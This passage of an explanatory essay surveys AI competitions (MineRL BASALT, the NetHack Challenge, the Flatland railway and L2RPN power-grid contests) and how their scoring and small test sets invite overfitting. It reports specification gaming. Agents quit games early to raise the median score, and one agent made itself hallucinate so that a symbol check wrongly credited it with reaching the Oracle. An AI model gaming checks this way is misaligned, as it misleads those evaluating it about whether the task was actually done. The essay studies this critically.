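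To make later comparisons possible, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) published *BEDD*, a dataset with the recordings, the 2022 judgments and the software for collecting more. A researcher can run a new agent in the same test worlds, but people must still compare its videos with the stored ones. The 2022 judgments took 273 hours and cost $14,849, or about $4.87 per usable comparison.

The seeds of the 11 test worlds for each task are public. Researchers are supposed to use these worlds only for testing, but nothing prevents them from training agents there.

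The judges' answers to the specific questions may be the most useful part of the dataset. They show that GoUp's agent made waterfalls nearly as often as people did but was much worse at choosing a location and taking a good picture, which a simple test for a waterfall would have missed.

### The tasks in 2026

The most recent work to reuse the tasks measured success rates instead of using human judges. In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (October 2026), Ryu, Chen and colleagues introduced Mirror, an agent with two parts. A video model generates the next few moments of successful play, and a second network works out which keys and mouse movements would produce them. They trained the video model on recordings of people doing the BASALT tasks, but the second network learned the controls from five hours of its own play, without any recordings of human keystrokes.

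| Task | Mirror | GoUp | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 82% | 36% | 95% |
| Waterfall | 36% | 36% | 100% |
| Pen | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| House | 0% | 91% | 100% |

Mirror was the first agent to complete the waterfall task by learned behaviour alone. No learned agent in the comparison completed the pen or house task, including several newer models that follow written instructions. GoUp's scripts from 2022 still do better on both tasks. With only 11 test worlds, a 36% success rate is four successes, so small differences between agents mean little.

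Success rates are cheaper and easier to repeat than human comparisons, but they don't measure how well an agent did a task. Judged by success rate, GoUp builds houses almost as reliably as people, but the 2022 judges, who also considered style and appearance, scored its houses at 1.11 and the humans' at about 2.3.

Other recent Minecraft benchmarks also rely on coded checks. *MC-EvoBench* (2026) has 80 tasks, one of which is to build a lit shelter, and a program checks the structure and the lighting. For *MineCEraft* (2026), a civil engineering specialist helped design 723 building tasks and chose instructions that a program could evaluate objectively, which would rule out a request for a "beautiful" waterfall.

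## NetHack 2021: hand-written programs against learned agents

The NetHack Challenge, another NeurIPS contest of 2021, openly invited hand-written code, whereas the BASALT organisers allowed it but expected it to do badly. Teams could enter a learned agent, a hand-written program or a mixture of the two, and there were separate prizes for entries with and without neural networks.

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 that runs in a text terminal, with letters and symbols for walls, monsters and objects. To win, the player has to find the Amulet of Yendor some 50 levels down, carry it back to the surface and offer it to a god. Players call this ascending. Death is permanent, and each new game takes place in a new dungeon. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), people often need years to win for the first time, even with outside help such as the NetHack Wiki.

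### New dungeons, same rules

The contest used the NetHack Learning Environment, which Heinrich Küttler and colleagues released in 2020 so that programs could play the full game. NetHack looked like a hard game to tailor an agent to. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022), the organisers' report, mentions hundreds of types of monster and object, and winning games that last hundreds of thousands of steps. The organisers also rotated the character's role, race, gender and alignment. An earlier task in the same environment had used only one character, so an agent could rely on a style of play that suited that character. The new task also gave agents the full keyboard, with 113 actions instead of 23.

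Random dungeons protect a test only if nobody can predict them. The makers of a bot called *SWAGGINZZZ* used a cluster of rented computers to work out which random numbers the game would produce next, and the bot won in 2,087 turns. An older bot, BotHack, had also won, but *LuckyMera* (Quarantiello, Marzeddu and colleagues, 2023) attributes that win mostly to an exploit. Neither trick worked in the contest's version of the game, and the organisers knew of no bot that had won that version.

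The rules of the game, however, are the same in every dungeon. Punching a floating eye is always a bad idea, for example, and players have spent decades writing such facts down. In the terms of the Procgen contest, every test was on a new level of the same game. New dungeons stop a program from relying on a memorised map, but they do much less to hinder one written by people who know the rules.

### The contest and its result

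The organisers offered $20,000 in prizes for the best entry overall, the best that made substantial use of a neural network, the best without one, and the best from an academic lab or independent researchers. They ranked entries by the number of games won, then by median in-game score, then by mean score. From June to October 2021 they ran each submission on 512 games. The 15 best entries in each category qualified for the final two weeks, when a team could have three submissions tested on 4,096 games each. The agent and the game ran in separate containers so an entry could not tamper with its score.

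Teams submitted finished agents, so the organisers did not control how much training went into them. KakaoBrain, which came second in the neural track, trained six networks, each for 10 billion steps, or 1,250 times the MineRL limit.

Over 144 days, 483 entrants registered and the organisers received 631 submissions. No agent came close to winning the game, so everyone tied on the first criterion and the median score decided the ranking. Hand-written programs took the top three places.

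The winner, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, a record for the environment, but the organisers rate this as only just above a beginner's score. In a sample of 20,000 games won by people, the average score was 6.98 million. AutoAscend did much better with strong characters. About one in 20 of its Valkyries, who are among the easiest characters to play, scored over 30,000.

### How AutoAscend plays

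About half of AutoAscend's work is keeping track of the game's state. The screen shows only the current level, so AutoAscend records the layout of every level it has visited, the objects there, which monsters are peaceful and how old each corpse is. It also works out what unidentified objects might be, for example from the price a shopkeeper asks.

The other half is deciding what to do. AutoAscend's developers divided the game into strategies, which are routines of several steps for one purpose, such as exploring a level. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus count 11 at the top level in *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023). One strategy can interrupt another. Combat interrupts exploration when a monster appears, and emergency healing interrupts combat when the character is badly hurt.

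In a fight, the program considers moving, hitting, shooting and zapping a wand, each in eight directions. It can also wait, or write "Elbereth", a word that keeps some monsters away. That makes

4 × 8 + 2 = 34

possible actions. A hand-written formula gives each a score, and the program carries out the one with the highest. To estimate damage, the authors drew on NetHack's own code and the wiki. They also wrapped sequences of keystrokes into single commands, since even throwing a dagger takes three keys: one to throw, one to choose the dagger and one for the direction.

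Three rules for food made a large difference, especially for characters who are poor fighters. AutoAscend eats fresh, safe corpses until it is full. If there are none and it is hungry, it eats rations from its pack. If it is fainting from hunger, it prays, but never within 500 turns of its last prayer.

Much of the rest is knowledge that only a NetHack player would have. The program can solve the game's boulder-pushing puzzles, and it dips long swords into fountains because this sometimes produces Excalibur. If it falls into a closed vault, it drops its gold and follows the guard out.

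### RAPH and the size of the gap

The best entry in the neural track, RAPH, was also largely hand-written. Its team divided play into skills such as eating, exploring and fighting, and wrote fixed rules for choosing between them. Only fighting, which earned most of the points, used a trained network.

The network chose from 19 actions: eight directions for moving or hitting, eight for shooting, and three ready-made routines for waiting, praying and writing "Elbereth". During training, the team joined together the stretches of play with a hostile monster in view, so the network didn't have to learn what to do between fights. The team also designed the features that the network received as input.

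This explains why two accounts of the contest give different sizes for the gap between hand-written and learned agents. Hambro and colleagues report that the best hand-written program had nearly three times the median score of the best neural entry. That entry was RAPH, so they are comparing a fully hand-written program with a partly hand-written one. Piterbarg and colleagues put the gap at over four times. They don't name the two agents behind this figure, but they treat Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5, third in the neural track, as the best fully learned entry, so it is probably the one they mean. (The team chose its name well before OpenAI had a model called GPT-5.)

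The two figures are compatible because they compare AutoAscend with different agents. AutoAscend scored 5,300, so the first figure puts RAPH at about 1,800 and the second puts the fully learned agent below 1,325. The larger gap is the better measure of what learning alone could do in 2021, though even the fully learned agent had some human help, since the organisers and entrants chose what information the network received.

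### Playing for the median

The organisers had meant the median to be a tie-breaker. Because nobody won a game, it became the main objective, and several teams adapted their agents to it.

Suppose an agent plays five games and scores 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 8,000 and 40,000. Its median is 5,000 and its mean is 11,200. Stopping the best game at 9,000 would have lowered the mean to 5,000 but left the median unchanged. Improving the 2,000 score to 6,000 instead would have raised the median to 6,000. An agent already doing well in a game therefore gains nothing by playing on. It may even lose, because the final allowed about a day for 4,096 games, or one finished game every 21 seconds, and some agents did not finish them all.

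Hambro and colleagues found that some agents deliberately ended games once they had passed a certain score. They saw signs of this in RAPH and the second-placed hand-written program, which quit 46% and 44% of their games respectively. Quitting alone doesn't prove that an agent ended the game because of its score. AutoAscend quit 34% of its games, but the organisers don't include it among the agents that stopped early.

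Some agents also stayed on the top levels of the dungeon, where the monsters are weaker. RAPH and the third neural entry mostly kept to the first level. This protects a weak character long enough to collect some points, but food runs out quickly when an agent doesn't explore, and many starved or died after fainting from hunger. It also makes winning impossible, because the amulet is at the bottom.

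Hunger was a problem for AutoAscend too. In 32% of its games, the character had fainted from lack of food when the game ended. Its rules may have contributed, since they have the character pray only once it is fainting.

If the goal is to win NetHack, hiding on the upper levels is a simple case of evaluation overfitting. Ranking by the median was still a reasonable choice. Scores vary so much between characters that, under the mean, a few lucky Valkyries could have decided the ranking, and teams would have had little reason to work on Tourists and Healers. The in-game score itself is a deeper problem, because a player can win with as few as 12,200 points, and some experts try to win with as few as possible.

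Hambro and colleagues suggest that a future contest could count achievements along the way instead. Agents can exploit flaws in those checks as well. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent whose task was to reach the Oracle, a character who lives some way down the dungeon. The agent made itself hallucinate, which causes the game to draw creatures as other creatures, until something next to it looked like the Oracle. The environment only checked for the Oracle's symbol beside the agent, so it counted the task as done. Earlier agents had not discovered this exploit.

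### What researchers can learn from a hand-written winner

One view is that AutoAscend's win exposed weaknesses in learning methods, and Hambro and colleagues name several. People can write a strategy such as "find the town in the mines" in a few lines, but an agent that learns by trial and error seldom finds such a long plan, especially when rewards are rare and there are over a hundred keys to choose from. Researchers also had no good way to give a learning agent the contents of the NetHack wiki. Finally, learning agents struggle to connect an action with its consequences thousands of steps later.

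The opposite view is that a program like AutoAscend produces nothing useful outside NetHack. Piterbarg and colleagues come close to this view when explaining their own experiments. They kept NetHack-specific features out of their networks and training, and accepted lower scores, because they wanted findings that would apply to other long, open-ended tasks. They point out that even RAPH and KakaoBrain relied on such features. KakaoBrain, for instance, trained separate agents for five of the harder roles.

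AutoAscend's code is unlikely to transfer to other domains. Unlike expert rules for a railway or a power grid, a routine for obtaining Excalibur has no use outside the game. By the standard of general learning methods, AutoAscend is about as overfitted as a program can be, but this was legitimate because the competition invited hand-written programs.

The first view still seems more useful. Without AutoAscend, researchers might have taken the fivefold improvement in learned agents since 2020 as a sign that the agents were playing well. The hand-written program showed that a much higher score was possible under the same conditions, but not how much of the gap came from bad learning and how much from missing knowledge. AutoAscend's programmers could draw on what other people had learned over decades of play, while most of the networks had to learn from their own play that rotten food is dangerous.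 To separate the two causes, researchers had to give a network the knowledge built into AutoAscend.

### AutoAscend as a teacher

The NetHack Learning Dataset includes 109,545 games played by AutoAscend, with every action labelled. These recordings don't include the reasons for the actions, so Piterbarg and colleagues modified AutoAscend to log which strategy it was using at each step. They then generated another 109,907 games, with over 3 billion steps.

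The researchers first trained a network based on Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5 to predict AutoAscend's next keystroke. They then built a two-stage version, in which the first stage predicts which strategy AutoAscend would be using and a small network specific to that strategy picks the key. After the same 48 hours of training on one graphics processor, the two-stage version had a 40% higher mean score in new games and a 50% higher median. A one-stage network with a larger output section did no better than the original, so the gain came from the strategies rather than the extra size.

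Piterbarg and colleagues also added a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and let agents practise in the game after imitating AutoAscend. Their best agents beat the previous fully learned ones by 127% in median score when trained on recordings alone, and by 25% when they could also practise, but remained well behind AutoAscend. Adding recordings improved scores so slowly that Piterbarg and colleagues did not expect data alone to close the gap.

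This supports the organisers' guess that learned agents lacked strategies. It is weaker evidence that the method would transfer to other domains, even though the network was designed with care. The division into strategies came from AutoAscend, so somebody had to write a good NetHack program before the network could learn from it. A domain without such a program would need another source of labels. Knowledge also wasn't the only thing missing, because a network trained on over 3 billion examples of AutoAscend's decisions still couldn't play as well as AutoAscend.

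### Language models take up the game

Later researchers kept mixing hand-written and learned parts. Quarantiello and colleagues built a framework in which either kind of skill can be swapped in, and their bot's score would have put it in the challenge's top six. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (Jeurissen, Perez-Liebana and colleagues, 2024) introduced NetPlay, the first agent to play NetHack using a language model that had no training on the task. It also used skills written in code.

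Tests of language models also moved away from the in-game score. BALROG, a benchmark that tests language models on games, measures progress in the *NetHack Learning Environment* from 0% at the start to 100% for a win. Progress is based on how deep the agent got or how experienced its character became, whichever is further along. An agent gets no credit for collecting points on the upper levels unless its character gains experience by doing so. The best model in BALROG's early results, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57%.

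Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026), in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, used the same measure to test how much hand-written skills help a language model. They wrote 78 skills, such as exploring a level or fighting at close range, and compared models that could use only these skills with models that had to choose every keystroke. Across 14 models with no training on the game, the skills raised average progress from 0.69% to 1.98%. They also cut the cost of a game by 86%, because the code took many steps without calling the model. GPT-5, the strongest of the 14, reached the fourth dungeon level in 84% of games with the skills and 3% without them.

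They also trained two small models by reinforcement learning. The better one, Qwen-3.5-4B, made this much progress:

| Training | Keystrokes only | Hand-written skills only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29% | 1.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.94% | 4.36% |
| Imitation of a larger model, then reinforcement learning | Not tested | 5.25% |

Hand-written skills helped both before and after training, but they didn't cover every situation. When GPT-5 fell into a vault, it had no skill for dropping gold, a need AutoAscend's programmers had anticipated. In a version of the test that allowed both skills and keystrokes, the model dropped the gold one key at a time, walked out and went back to using skills. AutoAscend couldn't improvise like this in situations its programmers hadn't foreseen.

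In work published in September 2026, Cupiał and colleagues described NetHack as far from solved. On September 21 a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, won the game on a public server after 37,140 turns, on its third attempt (Kenny, 2026, *An LLM Beat NetHack*). As far as Kenny could find out, no language model had won before. Kenny had spent part of the winter building a harness by hand (the code, tools and prompts that let a model act in the game) and had thought a very careful one would be needed, but Astra wrote its own. It used helper programs for the tedious parts, kept notes in files, and was allowed to consult NetHack's source code.

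So the win still involved code tailored to NetHack, but a model had written it. People would have to start again to adapt AutoAscend to a different game, whereas Astra might be able to write itself a new harness, though one game can't confirm that. Astra also played a dwarven Valkyrie, one of the easy characters, and a single win in three attempts is weak evidence of how often it would win as a harder one, such as a Tourist.

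In November the software-testing company Antithesis reported a more consistent result. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, dismiss earlier wins by bots and AI as narrow and dependent on lucky seeds and friendly roles. Their system finds a way to win within five minutes on nearly 80% of seeds. It searches through many possible continuations of the same game, so it loses only some computing time when it makes a fatal mistake. The search works in most dungeons, although each winning sequence of moves works in only one, much like a memorised sequence of pushes in Mountain Car. The entrants of 2021 faced a harder version of the problem, because their agents had only one life and had to choose each move without knowing how it would turn out.

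## Railways and power grids: contests where the domain is the purpose

The rule that two trains must not enter a single track from opposite ends is useful outside the simulator, unlike AutoAscend's NetHack tricks. The best argument for specialisation is that when a simulator models a real problem, the knowledge a team builds into its program may still be true where the sponsor wants to use it. Disguising the controls, as the MineRL organisers did, would be pointless here because real dispatchers know what a switch does.

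The sponsors also have a lot to gain from a narrow solution. *Flatland-RL* (Mohanty, Nygren and colleagues, 2020) reports that the Swiss Federal Railways (SBB) operate more than 10,000 train runs on a typical day and expect to need about 30% more capacity. New track is expensive, so a program that fits more trains onto the existing network would be worth having even if it could do nothing else.

### Trains that cannot turn back

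SBB had built a detailed simulator of its network, but it was too slow for trying out many ideas, so SBB and AIcrowd created Flatland, a much simpler railway on a grid. The German and French railways later joined as organisers. Each grid cell has room for one train and contains a piece of track, such as a curve, a crossing or a switch. At each time step, a train can go forward, turn left or right, stop, or carry on as before.

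Trains can reverse only at a dead end, so two that meet head-on on a single track are stuck for the rest of the run. This deadlock also blocks any train that needs to get past them. Random breakdowns can ruin a good timetable within a few steps, and the program then has to reschedule the other trains.

Entrants could see the full state of the network and practise on randomly generated maps, while the organisers tested on maps they had kept back. In 2020, the score for each map was

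1 − (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₘ) ÷ (m × T_max)

where m is the number of trains, T₁ to Tₘ are their arrival times and T_max is the time limit, which also counts as the arrival time of any train that never arrives. (There was a tiny bonus if every train arrived.) If three trains arrive after 20, 30 and 50 steps and a fourth never does, with a limit of 100, the score is 1 − 200/400 = 0.5.

In the first contest, in 2019, most entrants used planning methods from operations research, the mathematics of scheduling and logistics. The winner reports in Andreica (2021), *Winning Solution of the AIcrowd SBB Flatland Challenge 2019-2020*, that on average 99% of trains reached their destinations.

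For 2020 the organisers added a separate track for reinforcement learning and gave each entry eight hours to work through an endless series of ever larger maps, expecting size and speed to become a problem for planning programs. Planning programs won even more clearly. The best planner solved 362 maps and scored 297.5. The best learned entry solved 336 and scored 214.2, a score the planner had passed after 15 minutes.

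### How the winning planner works

Li, Chen and colleagues describe the winning program in *Scalable Rail Planning and Replanning*. The program ranks the trains by priority and finds the fastest route for the first one. It reserves the cells on that route for the times when the train will occupy them, then finds the second train the fastest route that avoids those reservations, and so on down the list. A faster version of the search treats each stretch of time when a cell is free as one unit, so it doesn't have to examine every time step separately.

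This produces a workable plan quickly, but a poor one, because trains low on the list have to fit around all the others. The program therefore picks a few trains, deletes their routes and plans them again, keeping the new routes if they reduce total travel time. It repeats this process many times.

When a train breaks down, the others keep to the planned order at every cell. If train A was due to pass a switch before train B, B waits for A, even if the switch is free. This prevents deadlocks but causes some needless waiting. To reduce this, the program spends up to ten seconds finding better routes for trains that will use the same switches and crossings after the broken-down train.

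The last addition was lazy planning. The program plans only some of the trains at the start and leaves the rest until the first ones are moving, which saves time and keeps the network from filling up. With thousands of trains this mattered more than any other refinement:

| Version of the planner | Score in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Priority planning, with a fixed order after breakdowns | 282.6 |
| Faster route search added | 285.4 |
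| Repeated replanning of small groups added | 289.1 |
| New routes after breakdowns added | 291.9 |
| Lazy planning added | 297.5 |

Even the simplest version beat the best learned entry by 68 points.

In 2021 the organisers gave trains different speeds, earliest departure times and times at which they were due. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Rail Planning and Replanning with Soft Deadlines*, adapted the planner to the new rules. Among other changes, they gave priority to trains with little slack:

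slack = due time − earliest departure − shortest travel time

A train that can leave at step 100, needs 50 steps and is due at step 150 has no slack. One that can leave at step 0, needs 40 steps and is due at step 120 has 80 steps of slack. The planner should schedule the first train before the second, even though it is due later.

The adapted planner won again, with 141.0 points out of 150, while the best learned entry scored 27.9. Most of the planner's strength came from its original method. In the team's tests, a basic adaptation scored 124.0, and all the further improvements together raised this to 125.2.

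So the method carried over to a harder version of the task, although people had to adapt it. It is also less narrow than the contest might suggest, because Li and colleagues took most of its parts from research on multi-agent path finding, the general problem of moving many things without collisions, which also comes up with warehouse robots and drones.

### Learned dispatchers since 2019

Before the 2020 contest, Mohanty and colleagues tested learning methods on small maps with five trains. Their best agent, trained partly by imitating a planner entered in the 2019 contest, got 86% of trains to their destinations on new maps, while the planner got all of them there. Agents given an image of the whole map did much worse, at 58% in training and 34% on new maps, and the researchers suspect that these agents had memorised the track layouts.

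A year after the 2021 contest, *Multi-Agent Path Finding via Tree LSTM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) closed most of the gap. Its agents look further ahead along the track than earlier ones, and its network processes the branching routes as a tree instead of flattening them into a list. In tests that largely followed the contest's settings, the method scored 125.3, which would have put it between the second- and third-placed planners.

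That score overstates how useful the agents would be to a railway. Only 66% of their trains arrived, compared with 88% for the winner and 77% for the planner ranked just below them. On the largest maps, with 425 trains, only 39% arrived, but the score was still 0.72 out of 1 because a train that never arrives loses only part of its points.

The agents also had trouble with a change of scale. When there were 80 trains, a model trained with 50 got about half of them to their destinations. Further training with 80 trains raised this to about two thirds, and Jiang and colleagues eventually used four models for different map sizes. Their learned method therefore needed more fitting to the size of the problem than one might expect from an approach meant to adapt by itself.

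The most recent comparison favours learning. In *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations*, Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026) trained one policy to decide when a train may depart and another to choose its route. A train departs only once but makes many decisions on the way, so a single policy has few departure decisions to learn from, even though letting too many trains depart can easily cause a deadlock. With 80 trains, about half arrived and at most 5% were in deadlock, which was better than both the planner and the agents of Jiang and colleagues in the same tests. With seven or ten trains, the planner still got the most trains to their destinations.

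This is good evidence for separating the two decisions, but it doesn't show that learning has overtaken the winning planner. Castagna and colleagues ran all trains at full speed, which put about 64 of the 80 on the network at once, compared with about 46 under the mixed speeds of 2021. They attribute both rivals' poor results to this change. That is plausible for the learned agents, which had trained with mixed speeds, but less convincing for the planner, since all trains in the 2020 contest also ran at the same speed. Li and colleagues designed their full system to prevent deadlocks, yet the planner in this comparison often deadlocked, so it may have lacked some parts of the winning system. The comparison was also small, with 80 trains, whereas the planning method had previously handled 3,256.

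The learned policies themselves came partly from planning. Castagna and colleagues used a search program to generate the training examples, discarded those from trains that had failed to arrive, and trained the networks to imitate the rest.

### Keeping a power grid running

The French transmission operator RTE started the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competition in 2019. Agents must train in a simulator because, as *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) points out, nobody can let a program learn by trial and error on the physical grid.

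Electricity spreads over all the available paths in a grid, so operators can't send it down a line of their choice. If a line carries too much for too long, it disconnects automatically and its load shifts to other lines, which may overload in turn until there is a blackout. An agent can prevent this at almost no cost by switching lines on or off, or by changing which lines are joined inside a substation, so that the power takes different paths. It can also tell power stations to produce more or less, but this is expensive.

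The grid in the 2019 contest had 14 substations and 20 lines. The winner combined deep Q-learning with imitation of example decisions. The organisers concluded in *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) that controlling a grid this way was feasible but that an "important gap to optimality" remained.

The contest at NeurIPS 2020 used larger grids, with more than 70,000 possible switching actions. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes its two tracks. On the robustness track, an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. On the adaptability track, agents trained on five energy mixes, with renewables supplying 10% to 30%, and then had to handle mixes they hadn't seen.

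The organisers tested each agent on 24 hidden weeks, two from each month of the year, in steps of five minutes. A week ended early if any customers lost power. The score for a week depended on four fixed points:

| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Blackout at the very start | −100 |
| No better than an agent that does nothing | 0 |
| Whole week completed | 80 |
| Whole week completed and operating costs cut by a further 20% | 100 |

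No one earned any of the last 20 points, so 80 was the practical maximum. An agent that completed 15 of the 24 weeks and did no better than the idle agent in the other nine would average 15 × 80 ÷ 24 = 50.

### Rules, simulation and learning in one agent

Baidu, a Chinese technology company with no background in power systems, won both tracks, scoring 59.3 for robustness and 51.1 for adaptability. Huawei came second in both, with 46.9 and 49.3. The organisers' expert system, a program of hand-written rules, scored about 25 on the robustness track.

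The leading agents followed similar simple rules, such as doing nothing while every line was well below its limit, reconnecting lines as soon as possible, and returning to the original layout when it was safe. Their developers had also cut the list of switching actions to 1,000 or fewer. When a line came close to overloading, a learned model usually suggested several actions, and the agent simulated them before choosing one. The top ten entries on each track all ran such simulations.

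The scores of Huawei's robustness entry roughly show how much each part contributed. Its developers built an expert agent that searched through 200 selected actions and scored between 40 and 45. A network trained to imitate it scored about 40, and further training by reinforcement learning raised that to nearly 50. The simulation shows an action's immediate effect on the grid but can't predict later demand or breakdowns, so an agent that takes whichever action looks best now may cause trouble hours later. Reinforcement learning can correct for some of this because training exposes the agent to the later consequences.

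Baidu also began with a reduced list of actions and a neural network. In the last weeks of the contest, the team started improving the network with an evolutionary method, as the helicopter winners had done, and gained about ten points.

On the adaptability track, learning made much less difference. Huawei's entry, a simple expert system that simulated 200 actions in a fixed order, finished less than two points behind Baidu. Marot and colleagues accept that this limits how much value one can attribute to machine learning.

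On the robustness track, all the leading agents failed on nine of the hidden weeks, nearly all of them in winter, when demand is high. On the adaptability track, all the leading agents failed on seven, and in each of those weeks renewables supplied 27% or 32% of the energy. The 32% mix was slightly outside the range the agents had trained on, but the 27% mix was inside it, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation.

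One team, UN-aiGridOperator, scored ten points lower on the final test, which used different weeks, than on the leaderboard. Marot and colleagues attributed this to overfitting. The other leading teams kept their places and had similar scores. The team that had won an earlier L2RPN contest in 2020 did poorly at NeurIPS, though it wasn't very active in the competition.

### Grid control after 2020

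Later winners continued to mix methods. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) lists a 2022 winner modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, which uses a neural network to guide a search through possible sequences of actions. For a 2023 contest, it lists PPO combined with hand-written rules. Another approach, SMAAC, acts only when the grid is in danger. According to *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026), SMAAC's learned policy picks a target layout, and simpler steps then carry out the change.

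Progress towards larger grids is harder to see. *Learning to Run Power Networks* tests its agents on the 14-substation grid from the first contest in 2019, and so does *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (2026), which compares ways of describing a grid to a neural network. Researchers still find this grid, the contest's smallest problem, convenient to work on. Both papers hold out some scenarios for testing, but a small grid is a weak test of methods meant for national networks because the number of possible layouts grows so quickly with size.

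### The simulator as a proxy

The difference between the simulator and a real railway weakens the argument for specialisation. The sponsor wants to run a railway, but the contest measures how well a program runs trains in the Flatland simulator, so a team can fit its entry to the simulator at the expense of its performance on the railway. This would be uncertainty overfitting, and knowing the domain well does not prevent it.

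Mohanty and colleagues answer this objection by comparing Flatland with real railways. Its trains either move at full speed or stand still, but they point out that railways also plan with simplified travel times and add buffers to be safe. Allowing one train per cell matches the way signals divide real track into blocks. The switches and crossings copy Swiss ones, and the many single-track sections reproduce a major source of difficulty on real railways.

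For power grids, Marot and colleagues use a simulator that solves the physical equations for the flow of electricity. Its software also lets users plug in industrial simulators to try the same agent on a more realistic model.

These are good reasons to think that the simulators contain the central difficulty of each problem, but the winning entries still show some overfitting. In the 2021 Flatland contest, the slow simulator took about 95% of the two hours allowed, leaving the planner about seven minutes. Chen and colleagues therefore limited how long the planner spent improving its routes, since extra planning would have meant finishing fewer maps. A real railway has no simulator to wait for. This is a mild fault, because someone could give the planner more time.

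Andreica made a more worrying compromise in the 2019 entry. Keeping trains far enough apart to rule out deadlocks reduced the number that could get through, so Andreica relaxed the spacing and chose rules that had never caused a deadlock in local tests. Andreica acknowledges that deadlocks were still theoretically possible. The risk is reasonable in a contest, but a railway operator would want to know how often the rules fail under its own pattern of breakdowns.

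The power-grid agents depended on simulating actions before taking them. The contest grid was itself a simulation, so these previews were probably much more accurate than operators could get from a model of physical equipment. An agent that relies on them might do worse on a real grid, even one with the same layout.

### From the contest to the control room

The only way to find out whether the competition methods work in practice is to try them on operators' own data, and the railways have started to do so. Mohanty and colleagues report that SBB successfully adapted some of the best methods from the 2019 competition to its internal scheduling and data models, while the German railway was moving prototypes from Flatland to a more realistic simulation. They give no figures for how well the adapted methods performed. In 2026 Castagna and colleagues, two of whom work at SBB, wrote that most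 dispatching still relied on human expertise.

The railway simulation leaves out shortages of staff and rolling stock, which a dispatcher can't ignore. It also gives trains reaching their destinations priority over arriving on time. The program keeps the network moving partly by holding some trains back until they can no longer finish their journeys in the time left, which passengers might reasonably object to.

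The organisers have been adding such details. The Flatland Association's *ECML 2026* describes a contest, held from May to June 2026, in which trains had to stop at stations along the way. Under the rules in the Flatland Association's *Evaluation Metrics*, entrants lost 50 points for each skipped stop and 250 for each collision. The organisers encouraged reinforcement learning but still accepted planning programs. In *Flatland-rl*, which announced a Flatland contest in May 2026, Egli (2026) told entrants that their work "might influence how modern traffic management systems are implemented".

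The 2026 contest also used a single public map with 28 stations. In a contest like Procgen, this would have encouraged the tailoring that the organisers wanted to prevent. But a railway company has only one network, which changes slowly, so a program fitted to that network could be what the company needs. The contest's map isn't SBB's network, so SBB couldn't use an entry that depends on the map's particular junctions, but it might have a use for a procedure that fits a program to any given map.

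Both groups of sponsors mainly want programs that help their operators rather than replace them. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NetWork operation*, a progress report on a European project that covers both domains, describes AI as a complement to human decisions, and Marot and colleagues expect assistants rather than fully autonomous control. An assistant that fails in nine difficult weeks out of 24 could still be useful if it makes good suggestions in the others and the operator can tell when to ignore it. The 2020 scores don't measure whether operators could tell, because the agents ran the grid alone. RTE and its partners made trust between operators and agents the subject of their next contest, "L2RPN with Trust".

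## Narrow margins: when a leaderboard cannot tell the best entries apart

On the adaptability track of the 2020 power-grid contest, Baidu beat Huawei by less than two points over 24 test weeks. A different 24 weeks might have reversed the order. The test episodes in any contest are a sample, so every score depends partly on luck, and when the leading entries are close, luck can easily account for more than the gap between them.

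### 86 targets to 85

In January 2024, three student teams at MIT built agents to find a target in a simulated copy of a campus building. An episode ended when the agent hit a wall, used up 1,000 steps, or came within three metres of the target with it in view. *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (Prothmann, Gadepally and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner found 86 targets in 100 episodes and the runner-up found 85.

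Each agent has an underlying success rate, which it would approach over a very large number of episodes. A score from 100 episodes typically misses that rate by about one standard error:

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.86 × 0.14 ÷ 100) = 0.035

where p is the success rate and n the number of episodes. That is 3.5 points for the winner and 3.6 for the runner-up. Both scores are uncertain, so the standard error of the gap between them is larger, at √(3.5² + 3.6²) = 5.0 points. The winner's lead was a fifth of that. If two equally good agents each played 100 separate episodes, they would tie only about 8% of the time, so a gap of one target is no evidence that either is better.

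Testing both agents on the same 100 targets would not have helped to tell them apart. Only episodes in which one agent succeeds and the other fails can separate them, and a final score of 86 to 85 means the winner had just one more success in such episodes than the runner-up, such as three against two. Two equally good agents could easily differ by that much by chance.

To find out how many episodes would settle the matter, one can use a formula that Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026) derive in *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* for comparing two robots. With common choices for the error rates, it comes to

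N = 2 × 7.85 × V ÷ d²

where N is the number of episodes for each robot, d is the gap to detect and V is the variance of a single result. The factor 7.85 allows a 5% chance of declaring a difference between equals and a 20% chance of missing a real one. In the MIT contest V was about 0.12, so detecting a gap of ten points would take about 190 episodes per agent. Detecting a gap of one point would take about 19,000.

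Part of V comes from the scenes, because some are harder than others. This part largely cancels out when both robots face the same scenes. If it made up half of V, sharing the scenes would halve the number of episodes needed. However, Gläßer and colleagues warn that teams who know the shared scenes in advance may prepare specifically for them.

Repeating tests on the same starting configurations can't replace adding new ones. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), which tests robot policies three times on a fixed set of configurations, cautions that the spread between its runs reflects only randomness in the simulator and the policy, not the luck of which configurations are in the set.

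### The best of twenty equals

Luck matters more when there are many entries, because the top score is likely to belong to a lucky one. When several entries are equally good, the best score among them will on average be higher than their true level. The table shows how much higher, assuming the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed.

| Equally good entries | Excess of the best score, in standard errors | Excess in points, if the standard error is 3.5 |
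|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 3.0 |
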